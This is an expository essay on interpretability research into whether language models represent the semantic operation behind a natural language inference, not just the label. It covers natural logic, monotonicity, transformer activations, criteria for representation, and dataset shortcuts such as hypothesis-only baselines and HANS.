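# Whether language models internally represent the semantic operation behind an inference, not just its predicted label

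## Labels, semantic operations and transformer activations

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For example, given the premise "The company hired three new engineers last month", the hypotheses "The company did not hire new engineers" and "The company fired new engineers" both get the label contradiction, but for different reasons. The first uses "not" to deny the hiring, and the second replaces "hired" with a verb of opposite meaning.

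Both hypotheses are variants of a sentence that the premise does entail, "The company hired new engineers". The semantic operation is the change of meaning that turns this entailed sentence into the hypothesis being judged, here negation or the use of an antonym. A language model can correctly label both hypotheses "contradiction" whether or not its internal state also contains information about which operation was used. *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026), the source of the sentences about the company, investigates whether models contain this information by comparing six operations inside four language models. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

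### What the labels mean

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI, one of the standard NLI collections, from photo captions. They showed online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). This gave 570,152 pairs. They collected four more labels for each of about a tenth of the pairs, and all five labels agreed for 58 per cent of these. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a kappa score (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradiction.

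*Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) distinguishes three ways of turning "definitely true" into a logical relation. Here, *a* stands for the premise and *b* for the hypothesis; → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
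|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | neither of the other two |

Under the material conditional of classical logic, no pair could be neutral. A neutral pair would need both "a → b" and "a → ¬b" to be false, but the first is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false, and the second only when both are true. The strict conditional allows neutral pairs because it considers all possible situations instead of only the actual one. However, it also makes an impossible premise both entail and contradict everything. Existential import prevents this by requiring that the premise could be true, so every pair gets exactly one label. This requirement suits captions, because a photo of the scene exists.

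Blanck and colleagues also checked which reading better fits the predictions of a classifier they had trained on SNLI and some machine-written pairs. They took 3,023 pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled as contradictions and swapped premise and hypothesis. The classifier labelled 79.5 per cent of the swapped pairs as contradiction, 20.1 per cent as neutral and 0.4 per cent as entailment. Under the strict conditional, all of them should have stayed contradictions. Existential import rules out only entailment, so 99.6 per cent of the predictions are consistent with it. Blanck and colleagues cautiously conclude that existential import is the better fit.

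That margin is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that forbids one answer is easier to satisfy than a rule that requires one. The two readings also differ on a swapped contradiction only if the original hypothesis could not be true, and few captions are like that. Blanck and colleagues read fifty of the pairs that had turned neutral and found that half had "the man" in one sentence and "a man" in the other, which leaves it unclear after the swap whether both sentences concern the same person. The choice of reading doesn't matter for the engineers, because both readings give the same label whenever the premise could be true: entailment if the hypothesis holds in every situation that fits the premise, contradiction if it holds in none, and neutral if it holds in only some.

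The correct label can depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a boat that sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. Neither assumption works for every pair. Someone who never assumes a shared event will find contradictions only between universal statements, while someone who always assumes one must say that a report of a judge's appointment contradicts a report of somebody's lunch. SNLI avoids most of this problem by having both sentences describe the same photographed scene.

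The antonym example depends on this convention. A company can hire three engineers on Monday and fire two others on Friday, so "The company fired new engineers" contradicts the premise only if both sentences describe the same engineers and the same event. "The company did not hire new engineers" depends on the convention much less. It denies that any such hiring took place, so it contradicts the premise as long as it covers the same period. Two hypotheses with the same label can therefore also differ in how well justified that label is.

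### Seven relations behind three labels

Natural logic is a theory for deriving the relation between two sentences from the relations between their words and the contexts in which those words appear, without first translating the sentences into a formal language. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) treats expressions as sets. "Crow" stands for the set of crows, and a sentence stands for the set of situations in which it is true. Two sets x and y divide a universe U into four regions: what is in both, in x alone, in y alone, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives sixteen combinations. Nine of these arise only when one of the sets is empty or contains all of U, which leaves seven useful relations.

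| Relation of x to y | Definition | Example | Label, if x is the premise and y the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa | entailment |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European, French | neutral |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog | contradiction |
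| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

Cover appears when "not" applies to both members of an alternation. Nothing is both a cat and a dog, so everything is either not a cat or not a dog, and many things are neither a cat nor a dog. Most antonyms are also related by alternation, because they leave a middle. Water may be neither hot nor cold, and a company may neither hire nor fire. Inserting "not" leaves no middle, since a company either hired engineers or did not.

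NLI labels merge these relations into three groups and so lose distinctions that the theory keeps. To derive a label, MacCartney and Manning break the path from premise to hypothesis into single edits, find the relation that each edit produces, and then join the relations in order. In the company example, the premise forward-entails "The company hired new engineers", since dropping "three" and "last month" only makes the claim less specific. Adding "not" produces negation. Joining forward entailment with negation gives alternation, which corresponds to the contradiction label. No situation fits both the premise and "The company did not hire new engineers", though some fit neither, such as one in which the company hired a single engineer last year.

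If the edit replaces "engineers" with "software engineers", it narrows the sentence, which is reverse entailment. Joining forward entailment with reverse entailment leaves five of the seven relations possible. MacCartney and Manning treat every such indeterminate result as independence, the least informative relation, so the label is neutral.

The verb "fired" is harder. "Hired" and "fired" are alternatives as verbs, but sentences containing them can both be true, just as "someone was early" and "someone was late" can both be true if they describe different people. A company may have hired some new engineers and fired others, so the theory yields a contradiction only when the engineers are the same. Aljaafari and colleagues label "The company fired new engineers" a contradiction and "The company hired new designers" neutral. Each label is defensible, but the contradiction label assumes that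 the premise and the hypothesis describe the same event, while the neutral label assumes that the company may have made hires the premise does not mention.

### Monotonicity, and one operation with several labels

An edit's effect on the whole sentence depends on the context of the edited word. A context is upward monotone if a sentence still entails the result when a word in that context is replaced with a broader one. For example, "some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk". A context is downward monotone if the same is true when the new word is narrower, so "no fish talk" entails "no carp talk". Some contexts are neither. "Most humans talk" doesn't entail that most animals talk, or that most members of a particular smaller group of humans do.

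"Every" creates both kinds of context, since it is downward monotone in its noun and upward monotone in its verb phrase. In an example from *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), if every person bought a movie ticket, then every spectator bought one, and every person bought a ticket. Numbers such as "two" are upward monotone in both places, according to *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013). The "three" in the premise about the company is too, if it means "at least three". If it means "exactly three", the inference from "engineers" to "people" fails, because a company that hired exactly three engineers may have hired more than three people. Contexts also nest, and each downward one reverses the direction. "Without" and "nobody" are both downward, so in "nobody can enter without pants" the two reversals cancel, and the sentence entails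 "nobody can enter without clothes".

"Not" is downward monotone, which is enough to separate the operation from the label. Without the number and the date, only the noun and "not" vary. "Staff" is broader than "engineers" here because anyone the company hires joins its staff, and "software engineers" is narrower.

| Premise | Hypothesis before the noun changes | With "staff" | With "software engineers" |
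|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired new engineers | The company hired new engineers | entailment | neutral |
| The company did not hire new engineers | The company did not hire new engineers | neutral | entailment |
| The company hired new engineers | The company did not hire new engineers | contradiction | neutral |
| The company did not hire new engineers | The company hired new engineers | neutral | contradiction |

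When both sentences are positive, replacing the noun with a broader one preserves entailment, because a company that hired engineers also hired staff. A narrower noun gives neutral, because the engineers may not have been software engineers. With "not" in both sentences, the pattern reverses. A company that hired no engineers hired no software engineers, but it may have hired an accountant, so "did not hire new staff" is neutral. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) state the rule for these two cases as a short algorithm that finds the relation between the two nouns, reverses it if "not" is present, and returns the result. The algorithm also describes how they built their test set, MoNLI. In one of their pairs, three children who are not holding plants are also not holding flowers. Without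 "not", the entailment runs from flowers to plants.

The last two rows pair a positive sentence with a negative one, which adds contradiction to the possible results. Replacing a noun with either a broader or a narrower one can therefore produce any of the three labels.

Negation is no more tied to a label than the nouns are. Under the strict conditional, *b* and ¬*b* play symmetrical parts in the definition of neutral, so negating a whole hypothesis exchanges entailment with contradiction and leaves neutral pairs neutral. The original premise does not settle whether the company hired software engineers, and for the same reason it does not settle whether it failed to. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, put negation and the matching of events into one formula. They give a sentence the polarity +1 if it affirms an event and −1 if it denies one, and they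 set a further number *m* to 1 if premise and hypothesis describe the same event and to 0 if they do not. The label then follows from the product

r = m × (polarity of premise) × (polarity of hypothesis),

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim that John visited PlaceA is false, the claim that John did not visit PlaceA is true, and the claim that John visited PlaceB is unknown. The premise contains the same "not" throughout.

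Aljaafari and colleagues pair each of their six operations with one fixed label, and they acknowledge that crossing every operation with every label remains to be done. At least one of the fixed labels is also doubtful. They label "The company hired new staff" as neutral, although the premise plainly entails it. Substituting a broader noun turns entailment into neutral only in contexts such as negation, so a model that correctly answers "entailment" to their example would be marked wrong.

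Since the operation and the label can vary separately, an experimenter can keep the label and change the operation ("did not hire", "fired"), or keep the operation and change the label (the rows of the table). If a model represents only the label, its activations for the "did not hire" and "fired" hypotheses should be alike apart from the effects of their different words, and its activations for "software engineers" should differ from row to row. If it represents the operation, replacing the noun should have a common effect on the activations in all four rows, whatever the label.

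### Where in a transformer to look

Such a trace would have to lie in the numbers that the model computes between reading the text and giving its answer. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The sum is the residual stream, and for one token position it grows like this:

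h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer *l*, and h(0) is the vector of the token itself. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Without attention, no information from the position of "hired" in the premise could reach the position of "fired" in the hypothesis.

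In the models that Aljaafari and colleagues study, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last token of the prompt is the natural place to look because it can receive information from both sentences and the model predicts the next word from there. A final matrix turns the last vector of the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring label word counts as the model's answer.

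An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. It can be the residual stream itself or only what the attention heads or the MLP have added. Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single coordinates. A direction is a vector of length 1, and its dot product with an activation (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

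Several directions span a subspace, a flat slice through the larger space. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside it and drops the rest. In three dimensions, the projection of (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of the first two axes is (3, 4, 0). The squared length falls from 169 to 25, so the plane captures about 15 per cent of it. The same arithmetic works with thousands of dimensions and a subspace of only a few. In transformers, subspaces let different kinds of information share one stream. An attention head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write into subspaces that do not overlap. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

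To isolate the effect of an operation, one can run the model on the premise paired with "The company hired new engineers", run it again with "The company did not hire new engineers", and subtract the first activation from the second at the same layer. Subtraction removes what the two runs share, so the activation difference contains everything that differs between them, including the extra words "did not", the negation they express, and the change of label from entailment to contradiction.

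## What it would mean for a model to represent an operation

If two examples differ by extra words, a negation and a new label, the difference between their activations cannot by itself show that a model represents negation. The word "represents" also covers at least three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the activations differ systematically according to the operation behind the hypothesis, so that someone who saw only the activations could name the operation for an unfamiliar pair. A stronger claim is that the model works out the label partly from this information, so altering the information would alter the answer. The remaining claim is that the model has a single reusable computation for negation, or for antonymy, which also works on new sentences and words.

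A model can use information about an operation only if its activations contain that information. Whether it has a procedure for the operation depends less on either the information or its use. A model could have memorised that "hired" and "fired" are opposites and use that fact to label a pair containing them correctly, but have no comparable fact for two verbs it never saw together. A model could also rewrite any sentence in the negative on request, but still label NLI pairs by checking for the word "not".

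### A look-up table with perfect answers

A program could get every answer right on an NLI test by looking up each premise-hypothesis pair in a table that lists the correct labels. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that such a table can reproduce any finite function, including one that another system computes using representations. Every test is finite, so a perfect score could come from either kind of system.

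The program doesn't use operations, because its table has no column for them and its search doesn't depend on them, and it has no procedure for them either. Yetman compares such systems to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no entry for 13 × 12.

Whether the program has information about operations is harder to say. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

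I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Here Z is the operation, R is the row number and H is uncertainty in bits. With six equally common operations, H(Z) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The row number identifies the pair and the pair fixes the operation, so no uncertainty remains once the row number is known. The row number therefore carries all 2.58 bits, as does the printed text. The information claim is trivial unless it also requires that a probe trained on some activations can predict the operation for others. Randomly numbered rows fail this test, because knowing the operations for the first thousand rows doesn't help predict the operation for the next row.

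The label carries information about the operation that a probe can use. In the data of Aljaafari and colleagues, three operations lead to contradiction and three to neutral, so knowing the label removes one bit of uncertainty and leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Someone who saw only the correct label could identify the operation a third of the time, twice as often as by chance.

Language models are probably not plain lookup tables. Yetman cites a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Even when its developers withheld a quarter of the game tree, 99.98 per cent of the network's moves in ordinary games were legal. A looser kind of retrieval is harder to rule out. A translation program might sort English words by their letter pairs and give "kitty" the French word for "kitten", because the two share "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that such a program does represent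 something, namely the features it sorts by. That seems right, but those features need not be semantic operations. For example, a program that sorts hypotheses by whether they contain "not" can label sentences it has never seen by representing only the presence of that word.

### One cause behind many abilities

Philosophers have faced the same problem with human speakers. Gareth Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has twenty-one: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings, and an ordinary speaker can't state either, so it's unclear what could make one true of the speaker and the other false.

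Evans answered that a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if the speaker has a separate disposition for each name and each predicate. As Wright (1986) explains the view, which theory is right then depends on the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that make up those dispositions. That structure has observable consequences. If one state underlies a speaker's grasp of a name, then losing that state stops the speaker from understanding all ten sentences containing the name, and learning the name lets the speaker understand all ten at once. Someone who had learned the sentences one by one could lose one and still understand the other nine.

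Martin Davies developed this idea in 1987 and applied it to neural networks in 1990. He holds that a rule is real in a system if a common factor causes all the transitions from input to output that the rule describes. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies this account to language models. Altering a common factor should change every related output, while altering one memorised entry should change only that entry. If a model has a common factor for negation, damaging it should spoil the model's answers about "did not hire", "did not sail" and "did not sleep" together, but not its answer about "fired".

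Davies thought that neural networks could not meet the standard. If the same factor processes several inputs, they must share a property that triggers it, but in a network the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be close, since closeness can lead a transformer to process them alike. The evidence comes from experiments on stored facts, in which editing a model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location also changed its answers to rephrased questions.

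That reply works less well for semantic operations. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Opposites such as "hired" and "fired" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors are close even though a model must tell them apart to recognize antonymy. An operation is also a relation between sentences, so the vector of a single word cannot represent it. Any shared property would have to arise in later layers, after attention has combined information from the two sentences.

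The more serious difficulty is that the common cause may be something other than negation. All three "did not" sentences contain "not", so disabling whatever detects that word would disrupt the model's answers about all three, even if the model had no grasp of negation. Other sentences can help distinguish negation from the word "not". "The company failed to hire new engineers" denies the hiring without using "not", and "The company not only hired new engineers but also trained them" uses "not" without denying the hiring. If disabling the common cause disrupts the model's answers about "failed to hire" but not those about "not only hired", that cause has more to do with negation than with the word.

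The three claims don't depend on calling any of this "knowledge". Budding leaves open whether that term is right, because a system can follow a rule without having the concepts needed to state it.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophers' requirements into experiments. Harding divides a network at some layer, so that the layers below produce an activation and the layers above turn it into an output. The activations represent a property Z, relative to a given task, if they carry information about Z, the network uses that information for the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent Z.

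The information criterion requires a probe that predicts Z from activations it was not trained on. On its own, this is a weak requirement. Yetman remarks that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody would say that the map represents the ink.

To test for use, an experimenter changes h so that probes become less certain about Z, keeps the predictions of probes for other properties about the same, and checks whether the output gets worse. Write a(h) for the changed activation, g_Z for a probe for Z and g_Y for a probe for any other property Y. The two conditions are:

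H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Both conditions should hold for every plausible probe, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the activation. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. A jump to 99 per cent for "was" would suggest the experimenter had damaged something else.

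This test works poorly when properties are correlated. Each operation in the six-operation data has one fixed label, so anyone who can read the operation from an activation can also read the label. Making all six operations equally likely therefore destroys the information about the label, which violates the second condition. If the experimenter instead preserves the label and blurs only the differences between negation, antonymy and quantification, the model's answer should not get worse, because all three operations have the label "contradiction". With data of this kind, the test cannot show that a model uses the operation in addition to the label.

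Harding suggests running such experiments on inputs where one of the correlated properties changes without the other, and accepts that if there are no such inputs, it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. Suitable inputs exist for semantic operations, such as the same noun replacement in sentences with and without "not".

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. In Harding's example, BERT, a 2018 language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, a model might answer "neutral" to "The company fired new engineers" because it treats "fired" as just another thing a company can do, as designers are another group it can hire.

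Yetman thinks this criterion asks too much, because a system can misrepresent something and still succeed, or represent it correctly and fail. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, and someone who holds a perfect map upside down gets lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes. Experimenters could probably drop it here too, as long as they still look at errors. A model that mistakes one operation for another should make characteristic errors, which provide evidence that correct answers don't.

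Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto should help with any route through the city. This objection matters more for the claim about procedure than the first, because a model could satisfy all of Harding's criteria on NLI pairs without having a computation for negation that it can reuse on other tasks.

### Whether four criteria are enough

Aljaafari and colleagues set their own standard, which they call transformation-based reasoning. A model meets it for an operation if four criteria hold:

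- Consistency: the operation induces a stable subspace that generalises across inputs.
- Separability: a linear classifier can tell the operations apart well above chance.
- Causality: pushing activations along the operation's directions, or back again, changes the output accordingly.
- Independence: pushing along one operation's direction does not systematically move predictions towards another operation's label.

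They regard consistency and separability as evidence that the structure exists, and causality and independence as evidence that the model uses it. In their experiments, "output" means the NLI label, so they count a change from one label to another as a success under causality.

A model could do well by this standard without representing the operations. Suppose it finds the words in the hypothesis that are not in the premise. If they include "not", "no" or a verb, it answers "contradiction". Otherwise, it answers "neutral" if they include a noun and "entailment" if they don't. These rules give the intended label for all six hypotheses about the company and for the unedited one. They would also label "The company recruited new engineers" a contradiction, because "recruited" is a new verb. Suppose also that the model's last activation is just a record of the new words plus a vector for the label.

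Such a model would show consistency for negation, because "not" affects its activations in the same way every time. It would show separability nearly as easily, because "not", "no" and a new verb distinguish the three operations that lead to contradiction. Among the other operations, specification often adds a word, and abstraction tends to introduce general nouns such as "staff". The model would also pass the causality test, since the average activation difference for negation includes the shift from the entailment vector to the contradiction vector, and adding that difference to an entailed pair changes the model's answer.

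The independence criterion conflicts with the causality criterion, so it doesn't reliably separate a vector for an operation from a vector for its label. Negation, antonymy and quantification all share the contradiction label. A negation vector that produces contradictions therefore moves predictions towards the label of the other two operations, whatever the vector represents. Aljaafari and colleagues' measure of independence doesn't remove the problem. They apply one operation's direction to examples from another operation's set and count the label changes that exceed those from a random direction. When they add the vector, the hypothesis is still the unedited, entailed sentence, so an example from the antonym set contains no antonym yet. A vector that represented negation ought to turn that example into a contradiction as readily as one from the negation set. Little effect across sets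 could mean that a vector depends on the wording of the examples it came from.

Aljaafari and colleagues address part of this worry. They also train classifiers on pairs that all have the same label, and these still identify the operation more often than chance. This rules out a model that encodes only labels, but not the imaginary model, whose record of new words differs between "not", "no" and "fired". They also compare their results with random subspaces and random directions, but report no classifier that works from the text alone. In one of the four models, a classifier reaches 95.9 per cent accuracy on activations from the second of 36 layers, where its accuracy is more likely to come from the identity of the words than from a completed inference. They acknowledge that their data, which another language model wrote, may still contain regularities in wording.

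### Causal relevance and causal role

Successfully pushing a model's activations along a direction does not establish what that direction does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, and illustrates most of the five with examples from neuroscience. All five assume that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it.

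Their first principle is to treat the object of study as a hypothesis. Aljaafari and colleagues look for each operation in four directions at the last token, but a model could represent it in some other form, for example in the attention that links "fired" to "hired". The second principle separates information that is present from information the computation uses, as Harding does. The third distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the component does. The last two concern how the roles depend on one another and which parts of the explanation still hold when conditions change.

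Experiments on songbirds show why a component's relevance to a behavior does not establish its role in it. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after a while when they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions further along, so its effect does not show what the silenced region does by itself. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly compensate after an experimenter switches off an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and deriving predictions that differ from those of a rival account, including predictions about what should stay the same.

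Such predictions are easy to write down for negation, because its effect depends on the pair's existing label, whereas a push towards "contradiction" has the same effect on every pair.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer if the added vector negates the hypothesis | Answer if it only favours "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired new engineers | The company hired new engineers | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
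| The company hired new engineers | The company hired new software engineers | neutral | neutral | contradiction |
| The company did not hire new engineers | The company hired new engineers | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |

Aljaafari and colleagues add their vectors only to entailed pairs, as in the top row, and subtract them from edited pairs to restore the answer "entailment". The two accounts predict the same result in both cases. Tests of the other two rows would distinguish the accounts. Success there would be hard to explain by the label alone, but failure would not be decisive, because the vector might act on a layer where the model has already determined the label.

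### Four rival explanations

Any apparent evidence that a model represents an operation could have four simpler explanations: a surface cue, the label, the vocabulary of the examples, or information that the model has but does not use. Each requires a different kind of test, and ruling out one does not rule out the others.

To test for a surface cue, an experimenter can vary the wording while keeping the operation, as with "failed to hire", and keep the wording while changing the operation, as with "not only hired". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) adds a statistical check, which measures what a probe can predict from an activation beyond what it can already predict from a baseline such as word identity. With word identity as the baseline, properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier measurements had suggested. The check depends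 on the choice of baseline. For semantic operations, the baseline should include the words of both sentences, since "fired" is an antonym only in relation to "hired".

To rule out the label, an experimenter has to vary it separately from the operation. A probe that learns to recognise a narrower noun from positive pairs, where the answer is "neutral", should still recognise one when both sentences contain "not" and the answer is "entailment".

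Vocabulary is easy to confuse with a surface cue, but the two need different remedies. "Not" accompanies negation in almost any collection of sentences, whereas "staff" may accompany abstraction only because the writer of one dataset liked the word. Aljaafari and colleagues test their classifiers on pairs left out of training, but the same nouns and verbs can still occur in both sets. A stricter test would also use different words in training and testing, so that a probe that had only learned which nouns go with abstraction would fail on new nouns. It also helps to use the same nouns for opposite operations, so that "engineers" becomes "staff" in one pair and "staff" becomes "engineers" in another.

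These comparisons don't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hu and colleagues mention that the category of an object a person sees can be read from activity across much of the visual system, although only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove it or replace it with the information from another input, then check whether the answer changes as the operation requires.

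If removing the information leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used it, because it may hold a second copy. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice, where both halves of the brain hold activity that prepares a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity there quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Similarly, a model that detects negation from both the word "not" and the meaning of the sentence could keep its answer when an experimenter removes either signal, and lose it only when both are removed.

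## What a model's answers can and cannot show

Most evidence about NLI models consists of their answers, because collecting answers requires no access to a model's activations. Answers can be evidence that a model does not rely on a surface cue if the test includes enough pairs on which the cue suggests the wrong label. The standard datasets include few such pairs. In 2018, two groups measured how many labels a program could get right without reading the premise.

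### Labels without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67 per cent of SNLI's test pairs, while always choosing the most common label would score 34 per cent. On MNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it scored about 53 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network scored higher than always choosing the most common label would. It reached 69 per cent on SNLI.

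The clues came from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. When they needed a false caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true caption they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one they added a purpose. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged the last two habits, because their example of a true caption describes two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and their example of a neutral one has puppies running "to catch a stick".

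Some of these clues also reflect semantic operations. Replacing "dog" with "animal" is abstraction, and "nobody" usually signals negation. This makes the clues hard to remove. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would create a new clue, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed pairs. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

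If a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can predict labels better than chance, the data contain a shortcut, but a model that reads both sentences may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly (Easy) and the rest (Hard). The best of three NLI models scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on the Hard ones. It must have used the premise to score that well on the Hard pairs, and the drop could partly reflect pairs that are difficult for other reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was given premises with no useful information. Its accuracy still differed by 23.3 points between Easy and Hard hypotheses and fell below chance on the Hard ones, so the hypothesis alone was influencing its answers.

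*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on NLI data written by three language models. The classifiers did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different models contains similar clues to the label. Retesting Aljaafari and colleagues' findings on sentences from a second language model would therefore be a weaker check than it sounds.

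### Word overlap, frequency and plausibility

Another shortcut uses both sentences but ignores their grammatical structure. A program could answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that fit this rule and only 261 that contradict it.

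They then built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs on which this rule and two narrower versions of it are right half the time. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. On HANS it got at least 95 per cent of the entailed pairs right, but only 4 to 16 per cent of the non-entailed pairs, depending on the rule. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Crowd workers scored 75 per cent on entailed pairs and 77 per cent on non-entailed pairs, so these rules don't explain their errors.

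BERT was wrong every time it had to judge whether a sentence implied another with the subject and object swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". But other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but had not learned from MNLI how to use it for inference. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

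Newer results on HANS mostly concern small or older models. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT again scored 84.6 per cent on MNLI but only 9.5 per cent on the non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap. A method for finding shortcuts and training against them raised the score on those pairs to 54.3 per cent, though results varied widely between training runs. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3 per cent on HANS as a whole, which is close to chance.

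*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, on HANS and four other collections. Most scores were poor without solved examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The best models reached 80 to 90 per cent on some collections. Madaan and colleagues also read forty of the largest Llama's errors on MNLI and found that every sentence pair left some room for interpretation. Scores that high therefore partly measure whether the model reads ambiguous sentences as the annotators did.

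Larger models also use shortcuts. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that when a premise entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis tends to contain the more common verb. They divided a test set into pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that reverse it, then measured how often a model ranks an entailed pair above one that is not entailed (50 per cent is chance). Llama-3-70B did so 84.3 per cent of the time on the first group and 70.6 per cent on the second. Fine-tuning on an NLI dataset widened the gap for all four models they tested.

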